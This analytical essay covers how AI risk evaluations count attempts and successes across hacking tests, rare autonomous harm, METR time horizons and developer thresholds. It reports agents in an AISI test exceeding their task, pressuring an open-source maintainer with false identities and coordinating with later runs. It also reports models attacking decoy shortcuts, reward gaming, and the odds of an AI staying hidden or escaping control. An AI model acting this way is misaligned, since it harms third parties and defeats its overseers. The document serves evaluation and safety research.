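The Qwen model, which Erdem ran locally, was the least reliable. All its runs had the same target, so differences between tasks can't explain its failures. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one full success in ten runs would be 94%.

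An employer and an attacker might also judge its typical failure differently. In 52 runs, it stopped early, usually after breaking into one or two of the three services. If it had broken into two, an attacker would still have access to both, whereas an employee who reported a job as finished with a third of it undone would soon be in trouble.

GPT-4o-mini was unpredictable as well as unreliable, using 98 different strategies in 100 runs. An employer would find such a model hard to supervise. Erdem points out that consistency also matters to defenders, because an attack that follows a familiar path is easier to detect. Inconsistency that is a drawback in office work may therefore help an attacker avoid detection.

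The test conditions inflated these success rates. The instructions listed the stages of the attack and the tools to use, and the test software prompted any model that repeated itself or got stuck. The server also had weaknesses that a well-run organisation would have fixed. The study is useful mainly for showing how inconsistent older models were and how little this would have protected a weak target.

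### When every run succeeds

In the most recent evidence, the gap between the two kinds of score has disappeared on one difficult test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

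Single-attempt, best-of-k and all-k success were therefore all 100% for the two Astra models and zero for Sol, so it no longer matters which score an evaluator chooses. An attacker using either Astra model under the same conditions would not have needed to retry. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that the model will always succeed. The lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. At that rate, it would succeed ten times in a row only 8% of the time. The results are therefore far stronger evidence of danger from an attacker who needs one success than from one who needs ten in a row.

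The Zero Energy results also included no period of occasional success that could have served as a warning. The three models went straight from never succeeding to always succeeding, whereas on The Last Ones, AISI saw models finish in 3 of 10 attempts before later ones did better. AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Anyone who had planned to strengthen their defences once agents became slightly dangerous would have had no time to do so.

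A model that is reliable at one kind of attack may be unreliable at another. GPT-6 Astra still failed about half the time on Irregular's evasion tests. Evaluators therefore need to name the task when they call a model reliable or unreliable, whether at ordinary work or at attacks.

### Looking safe by failing

An agent can also appear safe because it rarely gets far enough to do harm. The chance of harm in a run is the chance that the agent reaches the risky step multiplied by the chance that it does harm once there. Suppose one agent reaches the step in 20% of runs and leaks private data in half of those. A second reaches it in 95% of runs and leaks data in 20% of those. The first leaks data in 10% of all runs and the second in 19%, so the first looks safer although it is more careless. If an upgrade lets the first agent reach the step as often as the second but leaves it as careless as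 before, its leak rate rises to about 48%.

Baek and colleagues dealt with this by marking a safety rule as untested whenever the agent hadn't taken the action the rule covered. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password by email. They left such cases out of the safety score and reported how common they were.

The adjustment noticeably changed the result for Model C, the only one of the three with downloadable weights. In Korea's runs of its own six tasks, 19% of the safety checks were untested. The model followed every applicable rule in 19 of the 50 runs that could be scored, or 38%. In the other ten runs, the agent had failed to do the work, and counting them as safe would have raised the figure to 48%.

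A model can get a good safety score without failing at its tasks. In Singapore's runs of its own tasks, Model B met 91% of the task requirements and passed all 290 safety checks. These tests covered accidental leaks by agents with honest users, so they don't measure misuse, but failure at the task can raise the safety score in any test where harm requires some skill.

Yang and colleagues show how an agent's interface to a website can affect judgements about attacks. They kept the agent the same, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and changed its interface to each website.

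| What the interface offers | Attacks that worked at least once | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per documented operation | 42 of 44 | 46 of 50 | 89% |
| One tool per workflow | 40 of 44 | 42 of 50 | 82% |
| Requests in plain language only | 17 of 44 | 23 of 50 | 41% |

The plain-language interface prevented more than half of the attacks, but it also supported fewer than half of the legitimate workflows. Some of this protection came from leaving out things that honest users needed, but not all of it. On the 21 workflows that all three interfaces supported, 9 of 17 attacks worked through the plain-language interface, compared with 15 through the interface with one tool per workflow.

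Success is also measured differently in the two columns. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in five tries, and some attacks had two wordings with five tries each. The score for legitimate tasks was the share of all attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeded half the time at everything would therefore have scored 97% on attacks with five tries and 50% on legitimate work.

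No attack failed because an agent refused to carry it out. Grok Build failed at two attacks that were possible through its interface, and it succeeded at one of them when Yang and colleagues doubled its limits on time and commands. A difference of two attacks is too small to rank the agents, and it would be a mistake to credit Grok Build's safety training for it.

Erdem nearly made that mistake. In an early draft, Erdem counted 91 failed requests to Claude Sonnet 4 as refusals on safety grounds, but the full logs showed that they failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The overload cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs, and the model fully succeeded in the other 61. An attacker whose requests failed this way would only have had to wait for the servers to recover.

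### One success in a favourable test

It is also a mistake to infer practical danger from a single success in a favourable test. The success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but it leaves the success rate almost unknown. If a model succeeds once in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0.25% to 45%. Across that range, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have between a 12% and a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once.

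More runs narrow this range without making the test any more like a real attack. Zero Energy has 23 successes and hardly any statistical doubt, but Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many ways in which it differed from a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
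- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users, no old equipment and no cloud services.

The last of these could help or hinder an attacker, since old equipment is often poorly protected. AISI also notes that better tools, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The test therefore doesn't show the most the models could achieve or how often they would succeed against a real company.

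Earlier hacking tools are a reason for caution about predictions based on such tests. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, user-friendly programs for finding and exploiting weaknesses caused similar alarm in the 2000s. They didn't make hacking effortless for everyone, and serious defenders adopted them too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person still had to operate those programs, whereas RAND's agents needed almost no expertise from their users. The commentary also warns that such changes are often most disruptive before defenders adapt.

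Reports of real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they have changed quickly. In early November 2026, the NCSC warned that cyber incidents could see an unprecedented rise over the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of vulnerabilities being found. Three weeks later, Martin reported, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

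Both reports can be right, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common while most newly found weaknesses remain unused. The later report is still evidence that criminals won't wait for dependable agents. The attackers relied on cheap models and familiar weaknesses, and a low success rate matters least under those conditions. The reports are much weaker evidence about well-guarded organisations, and a count of known incidents can't show how many attempts failed.

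## Harm from an AI system acting on its own

An AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. No attacker then decides how many times to try, because ordinary use supplies the attempts. Judging the danger means answering three separate questions:

- Can the model do the harmful thing unaided?
- How often would it do so in the situations it meets?
- How many chances do its deployments give it?

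A test of hacking skill measures whether a model is able to do harm, but not whether it would try to on its own. One model may be able to break into a company's network but never try unless a user tells it to, while another may try often but lack the skill to get in.

Suppose a model does something harmful in one run in ten million. Over ten million independent runs, the chance that it happens at least once is:

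- 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If a model takes a harmful action on its own in an average of one in ten million runs, a developer who tests it 10,000 times before release has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful action. For a 99% chance of no harmful action in ten million runs, the rate would have to be about one in a billion.

How much such a case matters depends on its severity and on whether anything contains it:

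- expected harm = runs × probability per run × share of cases not contained × harm per uncontained case

If an agent deletes a file worth $100 in one run in 10,000, ten million runs produce about 1,000 deletions and $100,000 of damage. Over the same number of runs, a one-in-ten-million behaviour that does $100 million of damage adds $100 million to the expected harm, a thousand times as much. Containing a behaviour reduces the risk in the same way as making it rarer. If containment stops nine in ten cases of the rare behaviour, the chance of at least one uncontained case in ten million runs falls from 63% to about 10%.

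### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

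| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8%, but it was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about the model's usual behaviour than nine unconnected runs would be. They also show how one unusual run can make later runs more dangerous, which the formula for independent runs does not account for.

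The test conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding its brief. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and it doesn't estimate how often they would act this way elsewhere.

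Containment worked, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, general monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test alerted AISI's security staff to unusual data transfers, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

### From 56% to none

OpenAI based a test on a similar failure, the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents working on a hacking evaluation compromised another company's systems. The test used the hardest tasks from that evaluation, some of them impossible, and added decoys that a model could attack as a shortcut. The safeguards that would normally block such attacks were not active. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, and that GPT-6 Astra never did, while still solving some tasks legitimately. In another test, where an automatic reviewer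 rejected one of the model's actions, Astra never tried to get around the decision.

Sol's 56% is about twenty times its rate in AISI's runs. Sol ran without its usual protection against hacking in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the situations it was placed in. Estimating a rate for ordinary use also requires knowing how often users' tasks offer a similar opportunity. If one run in 100,000 did, and Sol took it 56% of the time, ten million runs would produce about 56 cases.

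OpenAI doesn't say how many tests Astra's zero is based on, but even a few would show a large improvement. A model that attempted unauthorised access 56% of the time would get through ten tests without an attempt only 0.03% of the time. Showing that a behaviour is rare enough takes far more tests. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so even 300 clean runs would leave a rate of up to 1% possible. The five other models in AISI's test averaged only about nine runs each, so the upper bound for a typical one is 28%.

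Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to resemble real use. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and repeating the test doesn't correct for that.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Since nobody can run 30 million realistic tests for every kind of harm, researchers have looked for information in near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without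 waiting for the answer to appear.

They then used the ten riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the riskiest query in a much larger one:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
3. For a deployment with n queries, set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

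The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. If that factor is two, each tenfold increase replaces the highest probability with its square root. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of about one in 32,000, the riskiest of 10,000 about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 7.5%. An evaluator who had tried 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful response, but could still predict a serious weakness at 100,000 queries.

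Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the errors must have been very large.

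To study behaviour closer to that of an AI system acting on its own, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer across the full set. The forecast was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools, as the researchers acknowledge.

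The method assumes that deployment brings more queries of the same kind, that users don't adapt to the model's answers, and that the sample is large enough to show the pattern among the riskiest queries. The researchers never forecast beyond 1,000 times their sample size, because they needed real results for comparison. Extrapolating from a thousand queries to billions relies on the line over a range where nobody has checked it.

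Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a sample of a million will probably contain no such prompt, and no curve fitted to that sample can reveal the hundred or so that a deployment of ten billion will contain.

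Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next response. They counted how often it misbehaved and compared the rates with those after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the task that OpenAI had first seen in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

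For many behaviours, assuming that the new model would match the old one worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more useful when rates changed by at least half, and in those cases it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its realistic prompts also made models much less likely to suspect a test. But the researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misalignment at about three cases per 100,000 responses, which is 300 times the rate of one in ten million.

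Other methods make rare outputs more common and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generates harmful outputs with a modified, unsafe version of a model and gives less weight to those that the modification made more likely. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful output 95% of the time.

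Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare events in stages. If each stage finds the most extreme 10% of responses at the level the previous stage reached, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They used this method to study very long and repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their artificial prompts allow fair comparisons between models, but the results don't estimate how often real users would see these responses.

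Most of this work concerns single responses, but an agent that works for hours can encounter situations that nobody would predict from the opening prompt, as AISI's agents did when they found what an earlier agent had left behind.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Many of the most serious kinds of autonomous harm would require long stretches of competent work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually runs each one six times. It then fits a curve that can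 be written as:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR published its latest results in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new test suite includes much longer tasks.

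The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

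A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% success rate, ten tries per task would produce at least one success on 67% of all the tasks and success on all ten tries on 33%. If every task had a 50% success rate, those figures would be 99.9% and 0.1%. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will succeed at least once in several tries, or on every try.

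Some kinds of harm would demand much higher reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. According to a note for METR by one of the original study's main authors, measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, and the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

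The existing curve doesn't give a reliable estimate of the horizon at 99% success. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight. The formula puts its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes, but the curve has only two parameters, so that estimate depends mostly on its assumed shape. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, but that gives little information about how long they are now.

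### Research can absorb failures

An unreliable AI system can still be useful for AI research, because researchers can discard experiments that fail. This matters for safety because AI systems that speed up AI development could help produce more capable successors faster than people can examine them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If the chance of success were the same for every task, the agents would complete 91% of them within four tries. The real figure is probably lower, because the agents will fail some tasks every time. Udinmwen also reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so the company presumably finds the successes worth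 the failures.

Some research tasks tolerate failure better than others. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but at only 25% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The lower score may matter less, because a programmer can test code and throw away what fails, while an unnoticed fault in a large training run may waste weeks of computing. If a run needed 20 independent checks and each had a 79% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 0.9% of the time.

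Research also needs a verifier. A faster program or a lower error rate is easy to measure, but it may take a year of work to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Faisal reports that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that depends on judgement. Repetition will therefore speed up the measurable parts of research first.

### When one failure may end the effort

An AI system that tried to stay hidden for months, or to keep itself running without its developer's consent, would have much less room for error, like the spy's agent that had to avoid a serious mistake for 90 days. If staying hidden took 10,000 actions, each with a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed, the system would succeed only about one time in 22,000. Success would require reliability well above the levels METR can measure, so a long 50% horizon can't be used to tell whether a model could do this.

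A system might recover from some mistakes, for example by restoring itself after a crash, but being discovered is harder to undo. After a single alert at AISI, staff stopped every related test, disabled internal access to the most capable models and searched all 122 runs, where they found the other cases.

Making many copies would raise the chance that at least one survives undetected only if the copies failed separately. If each of 1,000 independent copies had a 0.1% chance of surviving undetected, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. But if discovering any copy led the developer to find and stop the others, each additional copy would make it more likely that all of them failed.

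| Risk | What supplies the tries | What a failure costs | Closer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harmful act during ordinary use | Every run of every copy | The harmless runs cost nothing | Best-of-k |
| Unauthorised shortcut on a hard task | Retries within and between runs | Possible detection | Best-of-k until somebody notices |
| Faster AI research | Repeated experiments | Computing and checking time | Best-of-k where a test can identify success |
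| Long concealment | None, since every action must pass | Perhaps the whole effort | All-k |
| Survival outside the developer's control | Separate copies, if any | That copy, and perhaps the others | All-k for each copy, best-of-k across independent ones |

The first three can therefore become serious while a model is still unreliable. Unreliability protects against the last two, but only as long as people act on the failures they detect.

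## Which measure should inform a risk judgment

Developers rely partly on test scores to decide how strongly to protect a model, and those scores depend on how evaluators count attempts. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at every task in a set of hacking tests. It would score 2% if the evaluator counts single attempts, 22% if one success in 12 attempts is enough, and 45% if one in 30 is enough.

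In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's system cards reported best-of-12 success on capture-the-flag tasks, while Anthropic's reported best-of-30. The two companies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable, because Anthropic's model had 18 more tries.

OpenAI often reported single-attempt success for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. This is harder to defend, because a laboratory can discard failed experiments just as an attacker can discard failed attacks. The institute found no mention of repeated attempts in the reports from Google DeepMind and Meta, while DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests.

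### How the 2026 system cards count

The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 still mixes several measures.

| Domain | Test | What the score counts | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | ExploitBench | Milestones reached in any of five attempts | 100% |
| Hacking | SRE-Bench | Single attempts; best of four | 88.0%; 99.2% |
| Hacking | ExploitGym | Break-ins through the intended flaw, within a token limit | 42.4% |
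| Hacking | Irregular's long scenarios | Average success; scenarios solved at least once | 59%; 9 of 10 |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | Correct answers; the same with refusals counted as correct | 55.8%; 63.1% |
| AI research | Debugging OpenAI's own experiments | Share of 41 bugs | 78% |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks over several turns | Chance of resisting all n attempts | A curve that depends on n |
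| Safeguards | Prompt injection | Average resistance per query | 99.79% |

ExploitBench's scoring method can give a higher score than an ordinary best-of-five measure. Each flaw has 16 milestones, and OpenAI credits every milestone that any of the five attempts reaches. If two attempts reach six milestones each, with four in common, and the other three add none, the flaw scores 8 out of 16, compared with 6 under best-of-five. An attacker benefits from the extra milestones only by combining progress from separate attempts.

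ExploitGym counts a break-in as a success only if the model uses the flaw that the test supplies. OpenAI reports scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores exclude break-ins by other routes, which would be just as useful to an attacker.

Biology evaluations seem to have moved away from consensus scoring. Astra scored 41.36% on 108 questions about laboratory protocols, which works out to 44.67 correct answers. Under consensus or best-of-k scoring, each question is marked right or wrong once, so the number of correct answers is whole. Unless the graders gave partial credit, 41.36% is probably an average over several answers to each question.

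OpenAI instead takes a cautious approach to refusals by counting every one as a correct answer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, against an expert baseline of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raises its score to 90%, which OpenAI treats as above its threshold. This method accounts for knowledge that refusals may hide, but not for what a user might gain by asking again.

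The two safeguard tests also use different measures. Against jailbreaks, Astra gets credit only if it resists all n attempts, which is all-k success. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports average resistance, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each of 200 independent attempts had a 0.21% chance of success, the attacker would still have a 34% chance of getting through at least once.

Anthropic has reported the success rate for single attempts on at least one hacking test where it might once have counted the best of 30 attempts. *Section 3*, a summary of the hacking tests in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 35 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. The single-attempt success rate on them was 100%, so allowing more attempts couldn't have raised it.

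Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro starts from the attacker's costs, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in their bottleneck analysis. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on cyber threat models, elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model) and outside testing.

### Could one success cross a threshold?

According to OpenAI's account of its preparations for Astra, a model can meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking in either of two ways. It can develop working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

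A model could satisfy the wording about many systems by succeeding once on each, because the wording covers what a model can do and sets no limit on failures. It would qualify even if it needed fifty tries per system. This seems reasonable for exploits, since an attacker can reuse one that works. A model that can break into only one system wouldn't qualify, even if it succeeded every time. The condition about new kinds of attack also uses the plural, but a handful of successes might be enough to meet it.

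OpenAI first applied a more cautious standard, concluding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it believed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

Part of the evidence came from attacks on real software. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into a hardened operating system in no more than 12 hours.

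OpenAI reports these times but not how many attempts it made on each target. The number of attempts hardly matters for judging whether Astra can do the work, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much computing time an attacker would need. If each attempt on the operating system takes 12 hours, an attacker needs 12 hours when every attempt succeeds and about ten days on average when one in twenty does.

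The evidence for "many" systems is less clear. Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets in an internal test modelled on software that OpenAI uses, and it found previously unknown flaws in several other products. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra met the threshold therefore depends more on what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many" than on the success rate.

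Other developers word their thresholds differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists its members' thresholds as of February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

| Developer | Threshold, in brief | Would one success be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network | Yes, read literally |
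| Meta, Cyber 2 | Reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them | No |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | No |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | It depends on the number of attackers and attempts |
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable flaws and automating their use | It depends on what "material" means |
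| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks | It depends on what "significantly" means |

None of these thresholds gives a success rate or a number of attempts. Meta's comes closest to specifying a measure, because "reliable" rules out a lucky success and the race with defenders sets a time limit. Even Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy wouldn't settle whether it meets Meta's threshold for company networks, because the range lacked the latest security updates and Meta's example is a fully patched network.

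The Forum leaves open how much evidence a developer needs before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. It also asks whether to judge the help that AI gives to a whole population of beginners or to one attacker planning a large attack. The answer affects which measure to use, because total harm from many beginners depends on their average success rate, while one patient attacker may need to succeed only once.

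OpenAI includes repeated attempts in its plans for safeguards. Its threat model for hacking covers them, and an account that keeps trying forbidden work may face review. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. If that is right, best-of-k success on one question overstates the danger from a beginner.

When a model fails every test run, the number of runs also matters. METR's (2025) example safety framework, linked to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has headings for adequate evaluation resources and rigorous evaluations. How much testing is adequate depends on how many tries an attacker can make. Largely ruling out a success within 100 tries takes about 5,840 runs, all of them failures, which would cost about $58,400 per task at $10 a run.

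OpenAI reports that part of its automated search for ways past Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. This is a useful measure of effort, but readers would need the computing time per attempt to convert it into a number of tries.

### Best-of-k or the average?

Best-of-k success appeals to cautious evaluators because a developer may be unable to undo a release, and outsiders may find better prompts or tools than the evaluator did. Extra attempts partly make up for the evaluator's weaker prompts and tools. Even one success in 30 shows that the model has the ability, and a better prompt may make success common. A developer deciding whether it can "rule out" a danger should therefore want to know about even one success.

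Best-of-k isn't a true upper bound, because an attacker may have 3,000 tries instead of 30, and more work on the model could bring out more capability, which is why OpenAI describes its own capability tests as lower bounds. The score also can't show improvement beyond 100%, which Astra reached on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. But if nobody can pick out the one good answer in 30, best-of-30 exaggerates what the user gets.

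Average success is a better guide to whether a group could use the model routinely, because an operation with a deadline can't retry indefinitely. Evaluators can also estimate the average without choosing a number of attempts, k. When criminals try many targets, the average determines the number of victims. A thousand attempts with an average success rate of 2% produce about 20 successes, however those successes are spread across tasks.

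But the average can stay almost the same while the best result changes. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra and Sol without safety training against harmful requests. On one difficult test, Astra averaged 0.728 and Sol averaged 0.726. According to OpenAI, one of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. Reviewers had doubts about that answer's efficiency and reliability, so its practical value is uncertain, but the averages alone would have given no reason to examine it.

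A developer can report both measures with little extra work, because both come from the same runs. Reporting the number of runs and successes for each task is more useful still, because readers can then calculate either measure themselves, at least for k up to the number of runs.

### Cost per success

An attacker can compare the expected cost per success directly with the likely gain. OpenAI reports that Irregular put Astra's cost per success at about a third of Sol's. If a successful fraud cost $500 with Sol, the older model, it would cost about $167 with Astra. Frauds worth between those two amounts would become profitable.

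Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models, so it in effect compared how many tokens they use. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much, the attacker would save nothing.

Cost per success doesn't suit a single target that shuts the attacker out after a failure, because the attacker can't try again. It also leaves out the size of the harm. Stealing a password and cutting off a hospital's power might each cost $500, but only the power cut would justify delaying a model's release.

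### The number of attempts as an input

A success rate and a price still don't show how many people attack or how often. Murray and colleagues include both in their models of cyberattacks:

- expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the expected harm would rise about fivefold, but a test of success rates alone would show only a 50% increase. In Murray and colleagues' models, no single factor explained most of the increase from AI.

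The formula suits thefts from separate victims, where twice as many successes do twice the damage. It overstates the damage from a harm that can happen only once. The 5,000 attempts would almost certainly cause such a harm, but the average of 100 successes would do no more damage than one. The relevant number for these harms is the chance of at least one success across all attackers.

Murray and colleagues argue that capability thresholds can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk, or whether the reduction is enough. A numerical model can at least show where experts disagree. Regulators could also use it to set a limit on expected harm, as they do in other high-risk industries such as nuclear power.

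The weakness of these models is their inputs. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one type of attack, discussed their estimates, and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. If credible estimates of attempts range from 5 to 500 a year, expected harm varies by a factor of 100 even when everyone agrees on the success rate. Murray and colleagues' warning against basing decisions on their exact figures therefore still seems right. The models are more useful for finding out which missing fact would change a decision.

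### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think it would suggest more precision than anyone has. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Their template for hacking has four steps:

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could enable serious harm, such as helping a non-expert attack critical infrastructure.
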